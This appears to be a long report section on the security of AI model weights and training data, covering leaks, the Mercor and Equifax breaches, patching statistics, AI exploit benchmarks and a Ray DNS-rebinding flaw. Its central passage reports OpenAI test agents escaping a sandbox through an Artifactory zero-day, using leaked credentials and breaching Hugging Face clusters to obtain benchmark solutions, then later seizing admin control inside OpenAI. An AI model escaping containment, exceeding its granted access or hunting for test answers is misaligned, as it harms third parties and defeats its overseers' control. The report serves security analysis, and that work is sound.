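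In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, soon confirmed that it was a Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early customer. The leaked files used fewer bits per parameter than the original and carried a watermark. Mensch described the model as an old one that Mistral had distributed quite openly, so it is debatable whether this was a leak of a leading model.

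Patching would not have prevented either leak, because the recipients had permission to read the files. A watermark can help a developer identify which recipient leaked a model, but only after the copy is in circulation.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Software flaws were central to the breach of Hugging Face by AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and runs commands. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could exploit software flaws, and it had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

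According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents escaped the sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They then searched Hugging Face for solutions to the exercises. On July 10, one agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents.

Hugging Face automatically processes datasets that users upload. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset used two flaws in this process to run code on an internal machine. The agents collected cloud and cluster credentials there and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets. They went from running code on one worker to gaining administrative access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

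Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or datasets.

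The accounts differ on how much the agents took. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) counts three partial datasets of CyberGym solutions. OpenAI gives sizes for two copied CyberGym files, 16 MB and 731 MB, and says agents also downloaded four private code repositories. The dataset and file counts may both be right, since an agent can open a dataset without copying it.

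This is a confirmed loss of private data, although the datasets were test material that a company probably wouldn't train on. The agents probably took little because they were not looking for more. A thief with the same access who was looking for customers' private models might have found some.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts and connect related ones. Its investigators then tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the attack commands they submitted. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that they could run themselves, and finished in hours what would usually take days. From this analysis, Hugging Face could identify which customer data the agents had reached, whereas the public reports on the compromised Ray clusters do not establish which data the attackers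 reached.

Hugging Face closed the two flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules for what can run on its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that a slow weekend response may have given the agents extra time, though Hugging Face doesn't say so.

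### Warnings before the breach

Patching promptly could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI (2026) describes the flaws at both companies as zero-days, and those in Hugging Face's dataset processing had no published fix. Revoking the 14 exposed credentials might have slowed the agents, but they could have looked for other credentials.

OpenAI had a better chance to stop the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. An internal team noticed unauthorized internet access around May 26. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, and on-call staff said the test could continue. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory.

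OpenAI then took that copy of Artifactory offline, revoked credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. It resumed the tests on July 7, and agents had internet access again on July 8. The escape that led to Hugging Face used a different flaw. Fixing the first flaw was necessary but gave little protection against an attacker that could quickly find another in the same program.

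The discoveries also left other companies with software to patch. Willison (2026) noted on July 28 that the release notes for a patched version of Artifactory list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. Anyone who still runs an older version now has known vulnerabilities in software that often sits inside a private network.

### A published flaw inside OpenAI

OpenAI also describes an incident that did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach but is more relevant to known vulnerabilities. On July 19, agents in a sandbox noticed that their machine's Linux kernel had a recently published flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They obtained an exploit, adapted it and gained full control of the machine, then moved laterally through the connected environment.

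In another test that day, agents from a different internal model regained administrator control of Artifactory. They used secret key material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. During the day, agents also gained administrator control of a cloud cluster and obtained tokens for the service where OpenAI stores secrets.

This is probably the clearest public example of a known flaw helping an intruder inside a frontier laboratory. In its description of that day, OpenAI doesn't give a date for the flaw's publication or for a patch, so the exposure window is unknown. It also doesn't mention any access to weights. The agents had been given exercises to solve, but a thief with the same control of the cluster might have looked for checkpoints.

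As part of the cleanup, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research models involved by July 23. On July 29, it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations. Finding every running copy took several extra days, even though the incident was serious and the whole company was involved in the response.

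### Mercor and the suppliers of training data

Developers also rely on the security of the companies that produce training data for them. Mercor, a startup, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On April 2, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a breach. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by a supply chain attack on LiteLLM, which happened months before the October attack described earlier.

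The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the Mercor breach to a group called TeamPCP, which stole a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner. In March, the group used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. They were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from machines that installed them. As in the October attack, installing new releases as soon as they came out raised the risk.

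Mercor's data losses are less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as 4 TB. The Next Web, citing court filings and the hackers' claims, divides this into 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and roughly 3 TB of interview recordings and identity documents. It treats the total as established, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* notes that Mercor had not validated the claim.

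None of the three categories is obviously a customer's training dataset, but a user database or source code could include instructions given to experts or some of their answers. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects may have been compromised. The Next Web says the breach may also have revealed how customers select and label data. A competitor could use those methods to commission new data, so they could be more useful to it than a sample of the examples.

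The breach of Mercor, a training-data supplier, is confirmed, but the theft of its customers' datasets remains an allegation. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, and OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training data had been exposed. These reactions show that both customers took the possibility of theft seriously, but they don't confirm it.

### Why no public theft of closed frontier weights is weak evidence of safety

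No public case shows an attacker stealing the weights of a closed frontier model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) through a known flaw that the developer had failed to patch. The July 19 incident at OpenAI involved a known flaw at a frontier laboratory, but there was no reported theft of weights.

The lack of evidence for such thefts doesn't prove that they don't happen. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public because someone posted the files for download. A rival company or an intelligence service would have good reason to keep its copy secret. A developer that notices a theft may not have to tell the public, because US breach notification laws mainly protect personal information and often don't apply to a loss that involves only weights.

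If each theft independently had a one in ten chance of becoming public, the chance that five thefts would all stay secret would be 59 percent (0.9⁵), and the chance that thirty would is only about 4 percent. Nobody knows the real chance of disclosure, and it is probably much lower for thefts by states. But unless almost every theft stays secret, the lack of public cases is some evidence that thefts are not very frequent, though almost no evidence that there haven't been a few.

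### The Equifax breach of 2017

The breach of Equifax, a US credit reporting company, began with a known software flaw that the company had not patched. The majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform published a detailed account of the breach in December 2018.

On March 7, 2017, the Apache Software Foundation disclosed CVE-2017-5638, a remote code execution flaw in Struts, a framework for building web applications. A patch was available the same day. The Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax on March 8, and on March 9 Equifax's security team sent the warning to more than 400 people, with instructions to patch within 48 hours.

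Nobody patched the portal that consumers used to dispute errors in their credit reports. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which also investigated the breach, found that the people responsible for installing the patch had not received the notice because the mailing list was out of date. Equifax scanned its systems for the flaw on March 15, but the scan missed the portal, where attackers had already run a test command on March 10.

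The theft started on May 13, 67 days after the patch came out. The attackers installed programs that let them control the portal remotely. They then found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to reach 48 other databases unrelated to credit disputes. They ran about 9,000 queries, of which 265 returned unencrypted personal information. According to the GAO, they copied the data out in small amounts over encrypted connections so that the transfers looked like normal traffic.

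Equifax had a device that should have inspected this traffic, but it couldn't read encrypted connections because a digital certificate had expired. The House staff say the device had been inactive for 19 months, while the GAO says the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach. Equifax noticed the suspicious traffic almost as soon as it installed a new certificate on July 29, and it shut down the portal the next day.

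The breach exposed the records of about 148 million people, including names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers. The attackers were active for 76 days. Prompt patching would have fixed the vulnerability they used to get in. If traffic inspection had been working, it might have caught them much earlier, and keeping passwords out of a plain-text file would have limited what they could reach from the portal.

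### Five points of comparison

The table compares Equifax with losses of private weights and datasets.

| | Equifax | Private weights and datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Internet exposure | A portal that consumers had to be able to reach | Usually on a private network, with indirect connections to the internet |
| Steps to the asset | From the portal to a password file, then to the databases | None for a trusted recipient, several for an outsider |
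| Size of the copy | Probably tens of gigabytes | From megabytes for a small dataset to hundreds of gigabytes or more for a large model |
| Whether the owner can revoke the damage | For card numbers, but rarely for Social Security numbers | For stolen credentials, but not for copied weights or data |
| Who is harmed | Mainly consumers | The developer, sometimes contractors and customers, and the public if a thief misuses the model |

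A developer can keep a training cluster off the internet, whereas Equifax had to keep its dispute portal open to consumers. This difference is easy to exaggerate because private systems still exchange files with the outside world. Hugging Face has to accept files from strangers, and one of those files carried the attack into its systems. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but its agents got out through a package store that was connected. A developer therefore has to patch the software that handles these exchanges as carefully as a public website.

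In both the Equifax and Hugging Face breaches, the first flaw gave intruders control of a system with limited access, and credentials they found there let them reach much more. The number of steps an intruder needs to reach model weights depends largely on how the developer arranges its systems. If a gateway holds a password for the checkpoint storage, an intruder who controls the gateway is one step from the weights, even if the storage is on another network.

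Personal records are usually small. If each of the 148 million Equifax records took up 200 bytes, enough for little more than a name, an address and a few numbers, they would total about 30 GB. That is less than a quarter of the size of LLaMA's largest model, about a fifth of the 150 GB post-training dataset described earlier, and about 40 times the size of the larger CyberGym file. Large weights are easier to notice in network traffic than smaller files, but size alone is a poor way to tell AI files from other sensitive data.

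The two kinds of loss also affect different people. Most people in Equifax's databases had never chosen to do business with the company, and they faced years of possible identity fraud. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by US federal and state authorities. When a thief copies weights, the developer loses the advantage it paid for in training, and outsiders may never be affected. But if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks or other crimes, the victims may have no connection with the developer.

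Mercor's customers may have lost commercial secrets in its breach, and a lawsuit filed on April 1, 2026, alleges that the breach also left more than 40,000 people exposed to identity theft and fraud. A breach can harm both groups when a supplier stores experts' identity documents alongside its customers' projects.

### Are stolen weights uniquely irreversible?

Irreversibility by itself doesn't set the theft of model weights apart from other breaches, though people who want stricter protection for weights sometimes argue that it does. A developer cannot recall a copied file, and Equifax couldn't recall 148 million records. Banks can issue new card numbers, but people seldom get new Social Security numbers and can't change their birth dates.

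A better distinction is that victims and institutions can do more to limit the damage from a stolen identity than from stolen model weights. A stolen identity is useful only if a bank, an employer or a government office accepts it, and each can ask for more proof. Consumers can also freeze their credit files, which makes it harder to open accounts in their names. A thief with a model's weights needs computing power but doesn't need anyone to accept the copy as genuine. A cloud provider could refuse to run a stolen model if it recognized one, but a thief with enough hardware wouldn't need a cloud provider.

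The thief also gets the model without any safeguards that the developer runs around it, because these are not part of the weights. OpenAI measured how often its models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself after the incident, so the exact factor may not apply elsewhere. Anyone using a stolen copy would have to rebuild these safeguards, and a criminal would have no reason to do so.

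The other objection is that weights lose value as better models appear, and the public leaks support it. In July 2023, less than five months after LLaMA leaked, Meta released Llama 2, a better model, and let anyone download it for most commercial purposes. Mistral's chief executive said the company's leaked model was already old.

If a model's commercial value halves every h months, a copy stolen t months after training finishes is worth 2^(−t/h) of its original value. Assuming h = 6 for illustration, a copy stolen after a year is worth a quarter of its original value. Under this formula, the newest files are the most attractive to thieves. A developer would lose the most from the theft of a finished but unreleased model, which may still be on research machines with weaker protection than the public service.

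A stolen model can remain dangerous after competing models have lowered its market price. If it can exploit known flaws today, it will still be able to do so in two years. It will have fewer targets if people have patched those flaws, but some systems can stay vulnerable for years, as happened with Heartbleed. Newer models may also help defenders find and fix flaws faster. The danger therefore depends on how quickly potential victims improve their defenses.

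A stolen training dataset may keep its commercial value longer than stolen weights, since a rival can use it to train several generations of models. However, a much stronger model may learn little from examples written for a weaker one. The original owner could commission better data, but it would have to pay for the work again and could not stop the rival from using the old dataset.

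## How fast flaws are exploited and how fast they are patched

Attackers began copying Equifax's data 67 days after a patch came out for the flaw they used. Recent figures suggest that many organizations still take weeks to fix flaws that attackers are already using. In 2026, the first recorded attacks on flaws in some AI software came within hours of the flaws' publication.

### Breaches that start with a software flaw

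Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents from November 1, 2024, to October 31, 2025. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, compiles the report every year from the records of police forces, insurers, law firms and companies that investigate breaches. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) counts more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. A breach is an incident in which data was definitely disclosed to an unauthorized party, so a break-in that only mined cryptocurrency would count as an incident but not as a breach.

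Attackers began 31 percent of breaches by exploiting software flaws, up from the 20 percent that CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives for the year before. Misuse of stolen credentials, which had ranked first throughout the report's 19-year history, fell to 13 percent.

Verizon's 31 percent excludes breaches caused by employees' mistakes or by people who misused legitimate access, which leaves 19,905 of the 22,000. If the share applies to all 19,905, about 6,200 breaches began with a software flaw. The LLaMA leak would probably be excluded as misuse of legitimate access.

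Some of the increase may come from a change in the sample. The new edition covers nearly twice as many breaches as the previous one, which covered 12,195 according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The share also varies by industry, from 20 percent in healthcare to 38 percent in manufacturing, so a different mix of victims could move the overall share by a few points. Such a shift probably doesn't explain a rise of 11 points, but it makes the exact size of the trend uncertain.

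runZero, a security company, points out that 69 percent of first steps were something other than a software flaw. Even perfect patching would leave most of these breaches possible. It wouldn't prevent all of the 31 percent either, since that figure doesn't separate zero-days from flaws that already had a patch.

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the increase to slow and incomplete patching rather than AI, noting that the breaches happened before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. However, Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes AI as accelerating attacks "from months to hours".

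### Fixed flaws and fixed machines

Verizon also examined how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with flaws in CISA's KEV catalog. The median organization had 16 of these flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Organizations fully fixed 26 percent of them, down from 38 percent. According to Zafran, another security company, the share left unfixed grew from 12 to 16 percent. Organizations presumably fixed the remaining 58 percent on only some of their machines.

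The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The clock apparently starts when an organization detects the flaw, which can be well after publication. A company that scans its machines every 30 days would take 15 days on average to notice a newly published flaw, even if its scanner could recognize it immediately. Those 15 days would come on top of the 43. (Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls the two figures means, but Verizon gives them as medians.)

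Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning and supplied data for Verizon's report, found in *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) that its customers had closed 91.1 percent of KEV records in the same 12 months. This is far higher than Verizon's 26 percent, probably because the two companies count different things. Qualys counts a flaw on one machine as one record, so a company that patches 99 of 100 machines has closed 99 percent of its records. Verizon seems to count a flaw as fixed only when every machine is patched.

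A rough calculation shows that both figures can be right. If each machine independently has a 91.1 percent chance of getting the patch, a company with 14 affected machines has a 27 percent chance of patching them all (0.911¹⁴). In practice the chances aren't independent, since one neglected team may run several of the machines. An attacker often needs only one unpatched machine, so for a company with copies of its weights in many places, whether every machine is patched is the more relevant measure.

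| Measure | 2025 | 2024 | What it counts | Start of the clock | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step was a software flaw | 31% | 20% | Breaches, without errors and misuse | None | Verizon |
| Fully fixed KEV flaws | 26% | 38% | Apparently each flaw in each organization | None | Verizon |
| Median time to a full fix | 43 days | 32 days | Apparently each flaw in each organization | Detection | Verizon |
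| KEV flaws to fix | 16 | 11 | Flaws in the median organization | None | CyberScoop |
| Median time to close a record | 9 days | 9 days | One flaw on one machine, closed records only | Detection | Qualys |
| Records open after 28 days | 35% | 27% | One flaw on one machine | KEV listing | Qualys |

The nine-day figure for closing a record is much lower than the 43 days for a full fix, but it excludes every record that is still open. If a company patched half its machines within a week and never patched the rest, its median closing time would still be a week or less.

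### How long flaws stay open

Qualys avoids this problem with a survival curve, which medical researchers use to track how many patients are still alive over time after a diagnosis. Here, the curve shows the share of records still open a given number of days after CISA lists the flaw. It includes records that nobody ever closed. The analysis covers 1.01 billion records over four years, each running from November to October.

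| Days after KEV listing | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Organizations closed flaws faster until 2024, then slowed to roughly their 2022–23 pace. The share of flaws still open fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364, so most of the 9 percent left after a year will probably stay open for a long time. Qualys suggests reasons including old systems that are hard to change, machines that nobody clearly owns, and limits on when a team may interrupt a service. A research cluster in the middle of a long training run could have all of these problems.

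The curve looks better than it should for two reasons. A flaw that CISA listed late in the year had less time to be counted as a long-term problem. The curve also measures time only from the listing of a flaw, when attackers have usually already begun exploiting it.

In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) argues that organizations fell behind because their workload grew. Total KEV records rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year, while the median closing time stayed the same. Organizations patched 63.7 million records before CISA listed the flaw, 30 percent more than the year before, but this was a smaller share of the total. Abbasi, who works for Qualys, a company that sells automated patching, concludes that only automated patching can close the gap.

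The data show that the patching workload grew faster than repairs, which supports his diagnosis. They give less support to his remedy, because they don't compare similar organizations with and without automated patching. Verizon suggests that there may be a "speed of light" for patching, since organizations at their best fix only 30 to 40 percent of KEV records in the first week after detection. That comparison goes too far, because the limit describes whole organizations with thousands of different machines. A company could still patch within a day the few machines that can read its weights, if it put them first.

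### Development tools come last

Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) sorts KEV flaws by type of product. Tenable, which also sells vulnerability scanning, found that development tools had the highest share of affected machines without a fix, followed by virtualization software (which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and remote management tools. In nearly all categories, more than half of the affected machines had no fix.

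This is much worse than Qualys's 9 percent after a year. Tenable seems to average across flaws, so a flaw in a rare tool would count as much as one in Windows. Qualys counts every machine, so common products that update themselves probably make up most of its total. The two companies may also have measured at different points after disclosure. For an AI developer, Tenable's ranking is more useful than its percentages, because AI teams depend on development tools and often share GPU machines through virtualization.

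### Why these figures don't describe AI laboratories

None of these datasets has a separate category for AI laboratories. Verizon groups victims by industry, using standard codes for sectors such as manufacturing and education, and Qualys's records come from machines that its customers chose to scan. The KEV flaws in those records are mostly in widely used business software. An organization could fix every one of them and still run an inference server with a serious flaw that CISA has never listed.

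The breach data also lean towards attackers who want money. CyberScoop reports that 88 percent of the breaches had a financial motive, and 48 percent involved ransomware, which victims notice because the attacker demands payment. The data are less likely to include someone who quietly copied a model. Espionage accounted for 21 percent of breaches in education, including universities, and 15 percent in manufacturing, compared with 3 percent in finance. Education and manufacturing may resemble AI laboratories more than the average victim does, because they also hold research and designs that a competitor or government might want.

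A frontier laboratory could patch faster than the median organization because it can afford a large security team and can update its own public services without waiting for a supplier. It could also patch more slowly because it has research machines that are hard to update. Unless laboratories publish their own patching times, the 43-day figure is best read as a warning about companies with ordinary security budgets, not as an estimate for laboratories.

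### Attackers who start early

Qualys also compared how quickly organizations patched and attackers exploited 52 well-known flaws with a confirmed date of first exploitation. For 46 of them, or 88 percent, the average organization took longer to fix the flaw than attackers took to exploit it. Faster patching could not have changed this for 29 of the flaws, because attackers exploited 26 before disclosure and three on the day itself. Among the 23 flaws first exploited after that day, the average organization was slower than attackers on 17, or 74 percent.

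The comparison is also between when a flaw is first attacked anywhere and when the average organization patches it, so an organization that patches a week after the first attack may not have been targeted during that week. The 52 flaws have unusually complete records, so they are probably more serious than the typical flaw in the KEV catalog.

Qualys cites Google's threat researchers, who put the mean time to exploit at minus seven days in 2025, down from minus one day in 2024. A negative time means that exploitation came before the patch. But a few long-running zero-days can pull a mean far below zero. In Qualys's own sample, attackers exploited one Windows flaw 182 days before its disclosure. The mean is therefore of little use for estimating how long a user has to patch a flaw that wasn't a zero-day.

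Mixing zero-days with known flaws can also inflate the exposure window. Attackers had an exploit for a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR 110 days before disclosure, and organizations then took 137 days on average to fix it. Qualys adds the two periods to get 247 days, but faster patching could have shortened only the 137 days after disclosure.

### From publication to attack in AI software

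LMDeploy is an inference server from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that can answer questions about images as well as text. In April 2026 its developers disclosed a server-side request forgery flaw, CVE-2026-33626, in the code that fetches images from the web. The security company Sysdig set up a vulnerable decoy, which was first attacked 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page (Sysdig, *CVE-2026-33626*, 2026).

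The result depends heavily on the choice of starting point:

| Event | Time (UTC) | Until the first observed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory in LMDeploy's own GitHub repository | April 18, 15:09 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| CVE record in the US National Vulnerability Database | April 20, 21:16 | 30 hours 19 minutes |
| Advisory on GitHub's main page | April 21, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| First attack on the decoy | April 22, 03:35 | |

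Sysdig uses the third date because advisories in individual repositories are hard to find by searching. That date is reasonable for measuring how fast a typical attacker reacts, but an attacker already watching LMDeploy's repository had three more days. Sysdig set up its decoy only after the main advisory came out, so the first attack on the decoy may not have been the first anywhere.

The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. The first tried to obtain the machine's cloud credentials, which on a real GPU server often give access to stored models and training datasets. According to Sysdig, no exploit code was public at the time, but the advisory named the affected file and explained which check was missing. LMDeploy's small user base gave it little protection. It had 7,798 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, which was about a tenth as many as some of the best-known inference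 servers.

Sysdig's decoys recorded an even shorter interval for marimo, a Python notebook program of the kind researchers use to explore data and test models. The security website infosecge reports that an attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the disclosure of CVE-2026-39987, which lets strangers run commands without logging in. CISA added that flaw to the KEV catalog on April 23, about 12 days after its disclosure. A team that waited for the listing would have started patching well over a week after the first attack. LMDeploy's flaw wasn't in the catalog when Sysdig published its account.

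These two intervals aren't directly comparable to Verizon's 43 days, because Sysdig measured the time to the first attempt against a decoy, while Verizon measured how long the median organization took to finish patching. Most organizations with an affected machine won't be among the first targets. Fast cases also attract more publicity than slow ones, so two cases can't establish an average for AI software. The two cases do show that a monthly patching schedule leaves an exposed inference server open for weeks after attacks have begun.

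### Can AI systems write the exploits?

Sysdig suspects that language models explain some of this speed. A model can use an advisory that identifies the faulty code and the missing check as instructions for writing an exploit. Sysdig has no evidence that the LMDeploy attacker used a model, but several experiments have tested whether models can write exploits from advisories.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of AI agents on 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that are public but that the target hasn't yet patched. The flaws were in websites, container software and Python packages, and the agents were given the public description of each. With five attempts per flaw, an agent that used GPT-4 exploited 87 percent. Agents that used GPT-3.5 or open models exploited none, and two conventional scanning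 tools also failed on all 15. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited only one of the 15 (7 percent), so finding a flaw was evidently much harder for it than exploiting one that had already been described.

Fifteen flaws are too few to support a general success rate, and the rate depends heavily on which flaws are chosen. CVE-Bench, a 2025 benchmark from some of the same researchers, contains 40 critical flaws in web applications, and the best agent exploited only 13 percent of them. The later test was larger and harder, which suggests that 87 percent was not a good estimate for published flaws in general.

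Scores then rose quickly on CyberGym, the benchmark whose solutions OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face. CyberGym uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. An agent gets a description of a flaw and the vulnerable code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The best agent in the original 2025 study succeeded on about 12 percent. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 83 percent for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic ran that test itself, and some of the old flaws may have been in the model's training data. Triggering a flaw, which often just crashes the program, is also easier than gaining control of a machine.

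The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures a wider range of attack skills. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from roughly 10 percent in early 2024. In April 2026 the institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies best to a poorly monitored network. Many of the steps also involve skills other than exploiting published flaws.

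OpenAI's July 19 incident is closer to the case that matters for model weights, because OpenAI's agents adapted an exploit for a recently published Linux flaw on a real machine inside the company. The incident doesn't provide a success rate, but it is strong evidence that agents have such skills outside benchmarks.

Most criminals seem to have used AI for more routine work, at least until late 2025. Verizon reports that the median attacker sought AI help with 15 known techniques, and some with as many as 40 or 50. Less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted malware Verizon examined used techniques with at most one known earlier example. This suggests that AI mainly made familiar attacks easier. That would raise the risk for anyone running old software, since exploiting a published flaw is a familiar attack.

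### Can AI systems speed up the repairs?

The same skills can help defenders. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that searched open-source code for flaws and repaired them without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had inserted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not inserted, and produced patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

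BountyBench, another 2025 benchmark, lets researchers compare attack and repair on the same software. It contains 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, fixed 87.5 percent of them and exploited 57.5 percent when it had information about the flaw. Custom-built agents showed no clear advantage for repair, so the gap may depend on the surrounding tools as much as on the model. A patch counted as successful if it stopped the known exploit and passed the software's tests, but it might still fail in some real installations.

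These results are good evidence that AI can shorten the time from discovery to patch, but they provide little evidence about the time from patch to installation, where Verizon and Qualys found the backlog.

Faster discovery may lengthen that backlog at first. The Center for Internet Security argues that more flaws are being found while the capacity to fix them stays flat, and that the excess has already forced some flaw-reporting programs to close, including the one for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Tenable makes a similar argument about Mythos. Over several years, AI could still help defenders more than attackers by removing old flaws from common software before attackers find them. In the meantime, each newly published flaw gives attackers a description to work from and means another update for the software's users to install.

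## Patching AI systems

Updating AI software takes the same steps as updating any other software. A team finds every copy it runs, matches the versions to published flaws, decides which to fix first, tests the new version, installs it, confirms the flaw is gone, and checks whether anyone broke in earlier. Most of these steps are harder in AI systems. CVE-2025-62593, a flaw in Ray, shows many of the difficulties, including some in the rules CISA introduced in 2026 for ranking flaws.

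### How a website could reach a private Ray cluster

Ray had no login until late 2025, so its developers needed another way to stop web pages from submitting jobs through a visitor's browser. Ray rejected any request whose User-Agent header, which identifies the program sending it, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers do. Ray's security advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) reproduces, explains that Firefox and Safari let a web page change this header, while a bug in Chrome prevented this.

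The attack also relies on DNS rebinding, which misuses the system that translates website names into network addresses:

1. A developer who can reach a Ray cluster visits a malicious website or sees a malicious advertisement. The browser loads the attacker's code.
2. The attacker changes the site's DNS record so that its name points to the developer's own machine or to another machine on the company's network.
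3. The browser still treats the destination as the same website and lets the code send requests to it.
4. The code changes its label and submits a job, which Ray runs.

Ray 2.52.0 fixes a vulnerability, described in a November 26, 2025 advisory, that lets an attacker submit a job through a browser inside the network. A firewall that keeps outsiders away from the cluster doesn't block these requests. The job could copy any checkpoint, dataset or cloud key that the Ray process can read.

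### Finding every copy

AI teams often install Ray as a Python package, so it may not appear in a company's ordinary software inventory, according to Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026). The security company recommends looking for it on developers' computers, in containers and on cloud GPU servers. A network scan for ports 8265 and 10001 can find running clusters, but it will miss a copy of Ray that accepts connections only from the laptop it runs on. The browser attack can reach that copy, so a team also has to search the installed packages on each machine.

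Anyscale tells Ray users to check for old versions in lockfiles, base images, the images that run automated tests, and long-lived notebook environments. A lockfile records the exact package versions a project installs. A base image is a template for building containers. If someone updates the lockfile, the next installation gets the new version, but existing images still contain the old one, so the team has to rebuild them and restart the containers.

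Research code can also be hard to patch because its author may have left. The inventory therefore needs to name someone who can change each system and list the weights and datasets that system can read. Without that list, nobody can tell whether a vulnerability in an old notebook server is minor or could expose an unreleased model.

### Matching versions to advisories

Even with a complete inventory, a scanner can miss a flaw if its database has no usable entry. GitHub's advisory for the Ray flaw dates from November 26, 2025. The Python community's advisory database published its entry on June 29, 2026, according to OSV's copy, *PYSEC-2026-520* (2026). A tool that used only the Python database would have missed the flaw for the 215 days in between.

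The US National Vulnerability Database had an entry for the flaw from the first day. But CIRCL's copy of the entry, *FKIE_CVE-2025-62593* (2025), shows that its status was still "Deferred" on June 17, 2026, meaning the database's staff had put off analyzing it. Scanners that rely on this analysis to identify affected products could also have missed the flaw.

Development builds are harder to check against advisories. The Korean training cluster described earlier ran an unfinished version of PyTorch, and an advisory that lists a fixed release doesn't show whether such a build contains the fix. Someone has to look for the specific code change in the build. Ray's advisory links to the code change for its own fix, so a team can check for it, but this is slow for a team with many custom builds.

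### CISA's four questions

On June 10, 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which ranks flaws for US federal agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases each deadline on four questions:

- Is the machine publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give the attacker total or only partial control?

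The answers produce 16 combinations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from a software security center at Carnegie Mellon University, lists them all:

| In KEV catalog | Automatable | Control | Deadline if publicly exposed | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
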